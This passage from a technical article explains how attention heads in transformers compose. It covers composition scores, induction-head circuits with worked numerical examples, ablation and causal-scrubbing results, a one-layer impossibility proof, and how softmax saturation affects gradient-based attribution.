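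In the earlier example, deleting h1 reduced the weight that h2 put on a useful position from 0.8 to 0.2. Suppose h3 uses what h2 copied from that position, and that this would add 5 to one of h3's scores if h2's weight there were 1. The term then adds 4 to the score with h1 in place and 1 without it, although the term is written using only h2 and h3.

The same three heads can also combine in a way that the expansion does show. If h1's output enters h2's values and the result enters h3's keys, the term is

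Id ⊗ (A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ W_QK^h3 W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1,

which is a virtual head feeding a key. Here h1 contributes some of the content, and its matrix appears in the product. When h1 acts on h2's keys instead, no product of the three heads' OV and QK matrices in sequence describes its influence, because that influence passes through h2's choice of position.

Expanding the scores behind A^h2 makes the hidden dependence explicit, but the softmax prevents substituting that expansion directly into the expansion of h3's score. Without softmax, the substitution is straightforward, and the term above has degree 4 in the embeddings if h2 uses only embeddings (one copy for h3's query and three for h2's output), or degree 6 if h2's key comes from h1. Explaining one attention score in a deep model can therefore require explaining the earlier patterns it depends on, and then the patterns those depend on.

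### Scoring composition from the weights

With so many possible terms, it would help to know in advance which pairs of heads are likely to matter. Elhage and colleagues proposed composition scores, which need no text at all. The score for K-composition from h1 to h2 is

‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖_F / (‖W_QK^h2‖_F ‖W_OV^h1‖_F).

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Q-composition score uses the transpose of W_QK^h2, and the V-composition score uses W_OV^h2 instead of W_QK^h2. The score is high when h2 reads strongly from the directions that h1 writes to strongly. Elhage and colleagues also subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

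Each head's matrix has a set of principal directions, some of which it amplifies more than others. Wang shows that the squared score is a weighted average of cos² θ, where θ is the angle between a direction that h1 writes and a direction that h2 reads. The average covers all such pairs, with more weight on directions that the heads amplify more. If either head's directions are random, the squared score averages exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, d = 768, so this corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

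A score of 1 requires both matrices to have rank one and use the same direction, so the score does not measure the share of one head's output that the other reads. If two heads use the same 64 directions, all equally strongly, the later head reads everything the earlier one writes, but the score is only 0.125. Two heads that put nearly all their strength into one shared direction could score close to 1 while passing along a single number.

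### The bug in the 2021 diagram

Because of the bug that Olah reported, the original diagram for Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model did not show these scores. To save time, its code worked with the factors of each matrix and used a shortcut that moved a matrix from the front of a product to the back. This leaves the trace and the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged, but does not generally preserve the Frobenius norm. For example, let A have a single non-zero entry, a one at the top right, and let B have a single non-zero entry, a one at the top left. AB is then zero everywhere, with norm 0, while BA equals A, with norm 1.

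For K-composition, the code was meant to compute

‖(W_Q^h2)ᵀ W_K^h2 W_O^h1 W_V^h1‖_F,

but one of the versions it computed instead was

‖W_K^h2 W_O^h1 W_V^h1 (W_Q^h2)ᵀ‖_F.

In the second product, h2's query matrix feeds into h1's value matrix. This product is large only if h1 copies information from the same directions that h2 uses for its queries and writes it where h2 reads its keys. An induction head needs this from a previous-token head because it compares the current token with a copied one. The faulty measure picked out such pairs and filtered out other composition, which made the model look simpler than it was.

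In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head, the central finding, is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens, whereas the earlier picture had one first-layer head serving all the induction heads.

### What a high score leaves open

Even when computed correctly, a composition score leaves out most of what determines a term's size. The K-composition formula includes the earlier head's OV matrix but not its QK matrix, so the score doesn't reflect where that head attends. A previous-token head and a head that always attends to the first token would get the same score if they had the same OV matrix, but only the previous-token head would be useful for induction.

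Composition scores also ignore sign, because they are computed from norms. Reversing h1's output changes no composition score, but in the example with an attention score of 9, it would turn the key from 1 + 2 into 1 − 2 and lower the attention score to −3. The formula also doesn't take tokens into account, so it counts directions that may carry little or no signal on real text.

Researchers also disagree about whether the formula measures even the potential connection well. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object that a few dominant directions can determine the score, and they found that a standard preprocessing step that simplifies the weights changes the score substantially. Their alternative, the Projection Kernel, treats all of a head's directions equally. It compares the 64-dimensional space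 that one head writes to with the one that another head's queries, keys or values read from, and adds up cos² of the angles between them. Identical spaces score 64, and spaces that share ten directions and are otherwise at right angles score 10.

In a two-layer attention-only model, the Projection Kernel was high for only two of the head pairs shown, each linking a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for one of these pairs and low for the other, and it was noisier across the remaining pairs. In GPT-2 small, the two measures rank head pairs similarly overall, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that drop comes from the selection, since choosing pairs that are high on at least one measure weakens any correlation. The disagreement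 still matters because researchers usually look at the top pairs.

Wang keeps the composition score and sees an advantage in its including how strongly a head uses each direction. Both positions seem reasonable, because the Projection Kernel measures how much two spaces overlap, while the composition score measures how strongly the overlap can transmit. Both measures depend on how one writes the model down. One could stretch a direction of the residual stream in every matrix that writes to it and compensate in every matrix that reads from it. Without normalisation, the model would compute the same outputs, but both measures would change.

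### Composition scores during training and in larger models

Training histories give some idea of how a connection in the weights relates to its use. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a two-layer attention-only language model with about three million parameters. The heads that would become previous-token and induction heads began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500. The first-layer heads among them increased their attention to previous tokens mainly between steps 6,500 and 17,000, and the induction heads formed after step 8,500.

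Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. This may be slightly too strong, because they also report that some first-layer heads attended more to the previous token during the earlier stage. Still, the heads had started to share directions well before the finished circuit was operating. A high score at step 6,000 would have been useful for predicting the circuit, but it would have poorly described what the model was doing at that step.

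*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) reports a more sudden change. It measures how well the best-matching directions in two heads' circuits line up, and shows sharp transitions in these alignment scores and in generalisation at the same time. The tasks and measures differ, so the two results needn't conflict, but the delay between connection and use evidently varies.

Wang calculated composition scores for every pair of heads in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives the share of pairs at least two standard deviations above or below the chance level in the smallest GPT-2 model and the largest Pythia model. (Pythia is a family of open models with public training checkpoints.)

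| Model | K-composition, above / below | Q-composition, above / below | V-composition, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Before training, only 2 to 3 per cent of pairs are that far above or below chance, so training produces the pattern. V-composition is below chance more often than above it in all seven models, which fits the small effect of virtual heads in the two-layer model. Wang leaves the reason open. The figures for Q- and K-composition suggest that earlier heads have many opportunities to influence later attention in full-sized transformers.

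Above-chance scores are too common to single out the connections that matter. Wang therefore compares each pair of heads with other pairs of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart, which leaves 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections in GPT-2 small. Head 11 in layer 4, a known previous-token head, comes out as the strongest K-composition source for all five induction heads. The Projection Kernel also links this head to induction heads, although Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the head scores highly with many other heads too.

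To test the model's behaviour, Wang grouped the heads by their connections and replaced the outputs of one group of thirty with constant averages. This destroyed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to predict the second copy of a random sequence. Replacing random groups of the same size, matched by layer, destroyed a median of 1.9 per cent, and replacing the five induction heads alone destroyed 60.8 per cent. The group found from the weights clearly matters for copying, but the intervention removed everything its heads do, so it can't confirm that the particular connections between them carry the information. Wang describes the map as one of potential connectivity rather than actual information flow.

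*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a data-weighted similarity measure to compare the spaces that different heads read from and write to. It also splits the value and output matrices into smaller components with specialised roles, and finds that these components are spread across several heads. If one computation can be spread across several heads, a score for a single pair may capture only part of the composition involved.

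## Induction heads, where two paths work only together

Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer attention-only models use composition mainly to build induction heads. An induction head continues sequences that have already occurred. When a text contains A B and then A again, the head predicts B, whatever tokens A and B are. For example, if a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head raises the logit of "Dursley".

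A copying head in a one-layer model is much cruder than an induction head. It attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, based on patterns in the training data, and makes them more likely to come next. An induction head uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text.

### The mechanism on A B … A

The circuit consists of a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later one. The prediction of B at the second A comes about in three steps:

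1. At B, the previous-token head attends to the first A and copies information about it into the residual stream. The vector at B now contains B's own embedding and, in other directions, a record that the token before it was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from A's embedding. Its key at B comes from the copied information about A, so the query and the key match, and B gets a high score.
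3. The induction head's OV circuit takes B's own embedding and copies it to the second A, where the unembedding turns it into a higher logit for B.

The head does not attend to the first A, because the key there describes the token before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, point out that B's identity determines what the head copies but not where it attends. If the current token has not appeared earlier, an induction head attends to the first token of the text. The value vector there is small, so the head adds little.

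In the expansion of the attention scores, step 2 is the key-only term

Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W, with W = W_QK^ind W_OV^prev.

If the previous-token head is perfect, the term adds x0_iᵀ W x0_(j−1) to the score for destination i and source j. When W matches each token with itself, this number is large wherever the token before j is the same as the token at i.

Step 3 is a single-head term in the expansion of the logits:

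A^ind ⊗ W_U W_OV^ind W_E.

The previous-token head's weights affect this term only through A^ind. So the path to the attention score sets an attention weight, and the path to the logits supplies the content that this weight multiplies.

### A worked case

Suppose the second A can attend to ten positions, including its own. The match gives B a score of 6, and the other nine positions score 0. The exponential of 6 is about 403, so B gets 403/(403 + 9) = 0.978 of the attention. If the logit of B is 5 times the attention on B, and nothing else in the model affects it, the logit is 4.89.

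Without the previous-token head, the key at B contains no information about A, so the score there drops to 0. The head then attends equally to all ten positions, and the logit is 5 × 0.1 = 0.50. Without the copying term, the logit is 0 no matter where the head attends.

| What is left | Attention on B | Logit of B | Cost of the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.978 | 4.89 | – |
| Previous-token head removed | 0.1 | 0.50 | 4.39 |
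| Copying term removed | 0.978 | 0 | 4.89 |
| Both removed | 0.1 | 0 | 4.89 |

The logit losses from removing each part separately add up to 9.28, nearly twice the total that could be lost. Removing both parts together lowers the logit by only 4.89. The difference, an interaction effect of 4.39, is as large as the effect of removing the previous-token head alone.

If we instead build the circuit up from nothing, adding only the previous-token head gains 0 and adding only the copying term gains 0.50, but adding both gains 4.89.

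What does the previous-token head do for this prediction? The answer depends on the state of the rest of the model during the measurement:

- With frozen attention patterns, removing the head costs 0, because the attention on B stays at 0.978.
- If the induction head recomputes its pattern, removing the previous-token head costs 4.39.
- In a model without the copying term, restoring the previous-token head gains 0. The attention on B rises from 0.1 to 0.978, but the induction head copies nothing from there.

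All three numbers are correct, and mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that separates direct from indirect effects, treats them as different quantities.

A gradient-based method would give a much smaller number. Because the attention on B is already close to 1, a small change in the score hardly affects it, and the logit changes by only about 0.11 per unit of score. Over six units, this slope would predict a loss of 0.64 instead of 4.39. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient-based attribution may, for this reason, obscure the crucial role of the token before the one an induction head attends to.

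### Random tokens and eigenvalues

On ordinary text, a head could attend to the right tokens because it has learned which words tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues ruled this out by drawing tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeating the sequence three times. The heads they had identified as induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. This is good evidence for the behaviour, but it doesn't show how the heads produce it.

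Elhage and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the weights. Copying requires W_U W_OV^ind W_E to raise each token's own logit. Matching requires W_Eᵀ W W_E to give a high score to a token paired with itself. They summarised both matrices by their eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it does not turn. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is the total effect of all tokens on themselves. Mostly positive eigenvalues therefore suggest copying in the first matrix and matching in the second. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both.

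The researchers argue that the positive eigenvalues are new information because a large composition score doesn't indicate sign. The test is therefore not circular, in their view, even though they first noticed these heads because of their large K-composition scores.

The summary is rough because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits. The test therefore shows copying and matching only on average.

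### Ablation with and without preserved patterns

Olsson and colleagues used the random-token test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token and raises the logit of the token it attends to. They followed 34 models through training and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times, all in models with one to six layers. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

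A full ablation sets a head's output to zero and lets every later head recompute its attention pattern without that output. A pattern-preserving ablation also sets the output to zero, but makes later heads use the patterns they had before the ablation. In the worked case, a full ablation of the previous-token head worsens the result by 4.39, and a pattern-preserving one does not change it.

The main results of Olsson and colleagues all use pattern-preserving ablations, with the full ones in an appendix. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. (Ablating most other heads seemed to increase it. The suggested reason is that a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more tokens left for in-context learning to get right.)

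The choice of ablation method should make no difference for the induction heads in these models, because they form in the last layer and no later head has a pattern that could change. The choice matters a great deal for previous-token heads, because a pattern-preserving ablation leaves their contribution to the induction heads' keys in place. The main results therefore support the claim that induction heads are necessary, but they don't measure how much those heads depend on the previous layer.

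Olsson and colleagues consider the ablations conclusive for small attention-only models but only suggestive for models with MLPs. They had no ablations for their largest models. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, later ablated induction heads in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Even a minimal ablation lowered performance on abstract pattern recognition by up to about 32 per cent, bringing it close to random.

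*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests the earlier half of the circuit in two models with about a billion parameters each. It measures how often the right token has the highest logit on synthetic induction sequences, before and after ablating the previous-token heads:

| Model | Heads ablated | Intact | Previous-token heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
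| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |

The effect is in the expected direction, but there was very little induction before ablation. In OLMo, ablating random heads changed the result more than ablating the previous-token heads did. The Pythia result is somewhat better evidence, and none of the heads ablated in Pythia were among those the same method had identified as induction heads.

### How much the simple account recovers

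Ablating a head shows that it matters but does not test a description of what it does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of such descriptions in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer attention-only models, his team replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and compared the increase in loss with that from ablating the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference.

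For the induction head, the idealised pattern attended to the first token of the text and to exact A B … A matches. It recovered about 65 per cent. Adding two-token matches, where A B C … A B leads to C, recovered another 10.

These tests show where the heads attend, but not which earlier outputs make the induction head attend there. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing for such questions. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that some activations do not matter, so researchers can replace those activations with ones from a different input and check whether the behaviour persists.

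The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two of the model's heads are induction heads, and one is a clear previous-token head. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to be useful. The intact model's loss was 0.160. When they ran the induction heads on an unrelated text and everything else on the right one, the loss rose to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 increase it recovered.

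In the simple account, the induction heads' queries and values come from the token embeddings alone, and their keys come only from the previous-token head attending one position back. To test the claim about queries, for example, the researchers kept the embeddings in the queries but took all first-layer outputs there from the unrelated text. This recovered 51 per cent. Testing the claim about keys recovered 79 per cent and testing the claim about values recovered 90 per cent, but testing all three together recovered only 35 per cent. The researchers call the simple account "quite incorrect" for these heads.

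They then refined it, and the table gives the share recovered at each stage. The last column is the product of the three separate shares and is not from the post.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| All first-layer heads count, but through attention patterns from the unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
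| Queries and keys also use the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Four first-layer heads run unchanged in queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Three of them act in queries as if they attended only to the present token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| The previous-token head's commonest exceptions also count | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

The fifth hypothesis builds on the third rather than the fourth. It recovers slightly less than the fourth but makes a more specific claim. Three first-layer heads often attend to every copy of the current token. Since these copies all have the same embedding, the heads' output is almost the same as if they attended only to the current position.

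The previous-token head's exceptions include punctuation and quotation marks. In "I've", for example, "ve" attends past the apostrophe to "I".

The joint result is always within about one percentage point of the product. If the losses added up, the simple account would lose 49, 21 and 10 points and recover 20 per cent instead of 35. So the three inputs behave like factors, as the two parts did in the worked case. Only the first row clearly separates multiplying from adding, because the two give nearly the same answer when each loss is small. The agreement is still striking, even though the data come from one model and the percentages are not true shares, since they can fall below zero or exceed 100.

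The simple account describes the most important input to the keys, since 79 per cent is a lot for one head restricted to one position. But it leaves out other first-layer heads that change the vectors from which the induction heads compute queries and keys. Causal scrubbing is also a severe test, because it replaces the supposedly irrelevant inputs with outputs from another text, which may disrupt the induction heads more than an average or a zero would.

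### Circuits with other earlier heads

Other models build induction heads from somewhat different parts. Elhage and colleagues describe two-layer models in which one first-layer head attends a little further back than the previous token. They presume that its purpose is a term of the form

A^(−1) ⊗ A^(−2) ⊗ W,

where A^(−1) attends one token back and A^(−2) two. On X A B … X A, the query at the second A then contains X and so does the key at B. Added to the ordinary term, this favours places where two tokens match. The heads that Scherlis tested matched two tokens as well.

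Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position vector. The induction head's query circuit then rotates that vector forward by one position, so the head attends to B. This is Q-composition, and it needs no previous-token head. The mechanism works only if the residual stream contains position vectors, as it does in GPT-2.

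*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. To complete A B … A [mask], the induction head has to attend from the mask to B. Every mask has the same embedding, so that embedding cannot tell the head what to look for. The previous-token head therefore supplies information about A at both ends, to the query at the mask and to the key at B. In the score expansion this is

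A^prev ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W,

a term with both sides composed, and it comes from a single earlier head. Other induction heads in these models do the same with a head that attends to the next token.

*Induction in Both Directions* finds that the neighbour head makes the largest contribution to the score at both positions. Without that head, the query would be the same at every mask apart from differences due to position, so the cross term can hardly be a small correction to the one-sided terms. Removing the head's output from the queries alone should therefore cause much of the damage that deleting the head would cause.

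### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the score between the second A and B depends only on those two tokens and their positions. The token before B has no way to influence it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this observation into a theorem about size. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the present token. A one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision can do this for sequences of length n only if

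hmp ≥ c·n

for some positive constant c. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of n.

The proof uses a two-player game. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her i-th bit. She has to send at least k bits, because otherwise two different strings would share a message, and Bob would name the wrong bit for one of them wherever they differ.

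Now place Alice's bits at the even positions of a sequence. Bob fills the odd positions with zeros, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and another question mark goes at the end. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The last token occurred once before and was followed by 0, so a model that solves the task outputs 0, which is Alice's second bit.

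Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. In a one-layer model, Alice can compute her positions' share of that average without knowing Bob's tokens, because a score involves only the source and the final question mark. For each head, she sends Bob her weighted average, which has m entries, and the logarithm of her total weight. Bob combines these with his own positions to compute the model's output. The whole message is at most a constant times hmp bits long, and it must be at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits long, which gives the bound.

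The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can move information about Bob's tokens into the vectors at Alice's positions, as a previous-token head does. Alice can then no longer compute the keys at her positions by herself.

The theorem is about growth with n and does not rule out one-layer solutions at ordinary sizes. The small models of Olsson and colleagues have 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, hmp is about 147,000, while Alice would need to send only about 4,100 bits. Yet their one-layer models did not form induction heads in training, probably because of the form of the attention score rather than a lack of capacity.

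An experiment by Olsson and colleagues supports this reading. They changed the architecture so that each head's key could include the key from the position before:

k_j → σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1),

where training sets α for each head and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. These "smeared keys" do the previous-token head's job inside a single layer. One-layer models with smeared keys did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

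### How training finds two parts that need each other

Neither half of the circuit helps much alone, so it is not obvious how training, which improves a model in small steps, produces both. The worked case suggests a partial explanation, which is that copying can begin to grow first. Even when the match score is zero, the head gives B a tenth of its attention, so each unit of copying strength adds 0.1 to the logit. A better match has no effect on the logit while the copying strength is zero, but becomes useful once there is some copying.

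In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified two-layer attention-only model trained to recall the label paired with an item earlier in the sequence. They prove that if all weights start at zero, 19 numbers describe the model throughout training, however large it is. In experiments, only three of these numbers become large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label that followed its earlier copy, and the third makes the model output that label. When they train only these three, the induction head forms slightly faster than in the full model.

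The paper also proves that the three numbers always grow in a fixed order, and that the total time increases with the square of the context length. The proofs assume idealised data and a model that keeps each layer's output in separate dimensions instead of adding it to a shared stream, so the exact rates may not carry over to language models, although the dependence on order seems likely to.

Experiments differ on whether previous-token heads and induction heads form together. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports that they emerged at the same time in a two-layer model trained on a synthetic copying task, just as the loss dropped around step 200. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) likewise describes a single learning phase on a task with item and label pairs. But in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, previous-token heads began to form first. Perhaps this is because knowing the previous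 token helps predict ordinary text even without an induction head, while on a pure copying task it is useful only to the induction head.

In the models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the amount by which loss was lower at the 500th token than at the 50th rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Barez and colleagues caution that ablating induction heads in a finished model shows only that the finished model needs them, not that their formation caused in-context learning to develop. The smeared-key models are better evidence for that, because changing the architecture shifted when in-context learning appeared, as the hypothesis predicts.

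Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation based on batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Whether they form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in the training text and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second.

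The abruptness does not seem to come from any special data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly throughout training. When the researchers replaced the influential samples from the period of rapid change with influential samples from other periods, the replacements also worked, and always better than random samples. Induction continued to develop even when they masked 95 per cent of the samples in that period. They conclude that the circuit builds up steadily until it reaches a threshold. A circuit of two factors would behave much like this, because when matching and copying are each at a tenth of their final strength, their product is at a hundredth of its final strength.

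## How softmax turns added scores into multiplied weights

An attention score is a sum with one contribution from each path. Softmax takes the exponential of that sum, which equals the product of the contributions' exponentials, so contributions that add in the scores multiply in the attention weights.

### The ratio of two weights

For destination i, the weight on source j is

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik),

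where s_ij is the score and k runs over every position that i can attend to. All the weights in a row have the same denominator, so it cancels from the ratio of any two of them:

A_ij / A_ik = exp(s_ij − s_ik).

If each path p contributes s^p_ij to the score, the ratio becomes a product over paths:

A_ij / A_ik = Π_p exp(s^p_ij − s^p_ik).

This law is exact. A path that contributes 2 more to the score of "brown" than to that of "quick" multiplies the ratio of the weight on "brown" to the weight on "quick" by e², or 7.39, whatever the other paths contribute. Two such paths together multiply it by e⁴, or 54.6. Removing a path divides the ratio by that path's factor. In the two-layer model with twelve heads per layer, a first-layer head appears in 25 of the 169 terms of a second-layer score, so deleting it removes 25 factors.

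The weights themselves follow a slightly different rule because they have to add up to one. If a new path adds c_j to the score of each source j, the old weight A_j becomes

A_j exp(c_j) / Σ_k A_k exp(c_k).

### Competition between positions

A path that adds the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the attention weights. For example, if a first-layer head attends only to the first token from every position, it writes the same vector everywhere. Its key-only term then adds the same amount to every source's score, which cancels in the softmax (ignoring normalisation, as before).

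A path can also lower the attention on a token without changing that token's score. In the example with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 0 for "The quick brown fox", "brown" has a weight of 0.61. If a path adds 2 to the score of "quick", the weight on "quick" rises from 0.22 to 0.68 and the weight on "brown" falls to 0.25. "Brown" still gets 7.39 times as much attention as "The", because neither score has changed.

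*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* accounts for this competition when tracing circuits. Its method divides what earlier components write into small pieces, each from one component and in one direction that the head reads, and calculates how much each piece adds to the score of every source. These contributions sum exactly to the scores, but the method ranks the pieces by their effect on the attention weight, which rises only if a piece raises the chosen source's score relative to its competitors' scores. It removes the top pieces one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

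An older version of the method used a linear approximation of attention and found much larger circuits. When Gemma-2 2B had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names, the older version's circuits averaged 688 components, compared with 87 for the new version. The softmax can account for only part of this reduction, because the new version also defines its components more narrowly.

### Splitting attention into position and content

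First-layer heads in GPT-2 offer a simple test of how far one can take the multiplicative law in a real model, because their keys depend only on a token and its position. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, approximated each key as a sum of a position part and a content part. Without layer normalisation the split would be exact. Normalisation divides by the length of the combined vector, which mixes the two, so Gibson replaced that length with estimates that keep them apart. The attention from a given destination to source i is then

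pos_i × content_i / Σ_j pos_j × content_j.

Here pos_i is the weight that source i would receive if all the tokens were identical, and content_i is the exponential of what the token itself adds to the score. If pos is 3 times larger for a nearby token than for a distant one, and content is 6 times larger for the distant one, the distant token gets twice as much attention as the nearby one.

Gibson compared the approximate patterns with the true ones for six heads on 100 random web texts. The approximation typically put about 5 per cent of the attention mass on the wrong positions. The product formula follows from the law, so the error comes only from splitting the keys. All six heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content. Heads with sharper patterns may be harder to approximate, because an error of 1 in a score difference changes the ratio of two weights by a factor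 of 2.7.

In such broad heads, competition between tokens can almost disappear. The softmax denominator sums over many tokens, none of which dominates, so it stays fairly constant within one kind of text. If it is treated as constant, each token's weight does not depend on the other tokens, and the head's output becomes a simple sum over the text. With this simplification, Gibson used the model's weights and one sample text to find neurons that respond to the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The denominators varied most for three heads that emphasise common function words, and programming texts produced outliers in two of them.

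### Saturation

If only one score in a row varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve. When one source has score s and nine others have score 0, the first source's weight is e^s / (e^s + 9). This weight reaches one half at s = ln 9, about 2.2, and then flattens as it approaches 1. In the worked induction example, the score of 6 for B gives a weight of 0.978.

The slope of the curve is A(1 − A), where A is the current weight. Gradient-based methods use this slope to estimate what would happen if the score changed. To predict the loss of attention when a score drops to 0, they multiply the slope by the score:

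| Score | Weight | Slope | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.178 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 0.214 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The prediction is reasonable for scores of 1 and 3, but at 6 it is too small by a factor of almost seven. Gradients become less useful for explaining why a head attends to a position as the head puts more of its attention there.

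The curve is also nearly flat when the weight is close to 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A path that adds 7 to that score raises the weight to 0.52, whereas a linear estimate from the gradient gives an increase of only 0.007. Gradients can therefore miss a path that would move attention to a new position, as well as one that keeps it where it is.

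Elhage and colleagues warned that gradient-based attribution can miss what a previous-token head does for an induction head, because the softmax saturates when an attention weight is near 1. They did not measure how often this happens.

### Recomputing the softmax

Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching. It multiplies the change in a component's activation between two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass produce estimates for all components, while activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

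*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared the attribution patching approximation with real activation patching in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It treated each head's query, key, value and output at each position as a separate component. Attribution patching ranked many important keys and queries far too low, often when replacing them substantially changed an attention weight.

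Their correction recomputes the softmax and uses a gradient only for what comes after it. For a query at position i, the estimate is

Σ_j (A′_ij − A_ij) × ∂L/∂A_ij,

where A′ is the pattern with the replaced query and L is the measure of the model's output. For a key, one also sums over all the destinations that can attend to it. Correcting every key and query takes less computation than two forward passes.

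In the induction example, replacing the key at B so that its score drops to 0 lowers the attention weight on B by 0.878. The logit changes by 5 per unit of weight, so the corrected estimate is 4.39, which equals the true effect. The ordinary gradient gives 0.64. The correction is exact here because the logit is linear in the attention weight, but an error remains if later layers respond nonlinearly.

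This only partly answers the concern about previous-token heads. The correction would identify the induction head's key at B as important, but not the previous-token head that wrote the information there, because the estimate for that head's output still uses a gradient that passes through the saturated softmax. To identify that head too, one would have to apply the correction to the connection between it and the key. Kramár and colleagues discuss extending their method to connections, but their experiments cover only components.

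They also fixed a separate problem, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either one hides a real effect. They evaluated the rankings rather than the size of the estimates because they expect researchers to check the top candidates with activation patching. That check reveals components ranked too high, but not those ranked so low that nobody tests them.

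### Later corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error arises in the network downstream of a component, so corrections at the component itself are incomplete. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion,

½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. For a score of 6, this raises the predicted loss of attention from 0.13 to 0.50, still well below the true 0.88. Dividing the change into five steps and applying the correction at each gives 0.90.

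Their results similarly show that large changes need small steps. On the name task in GPT-2, one step cut the average error for the five most important components from 18 to 12 per cent of the range of true effects, and five steps cut it to 3 per cent. In Pythia-410M, one step raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, while five steps reduced it to 18 per cent.

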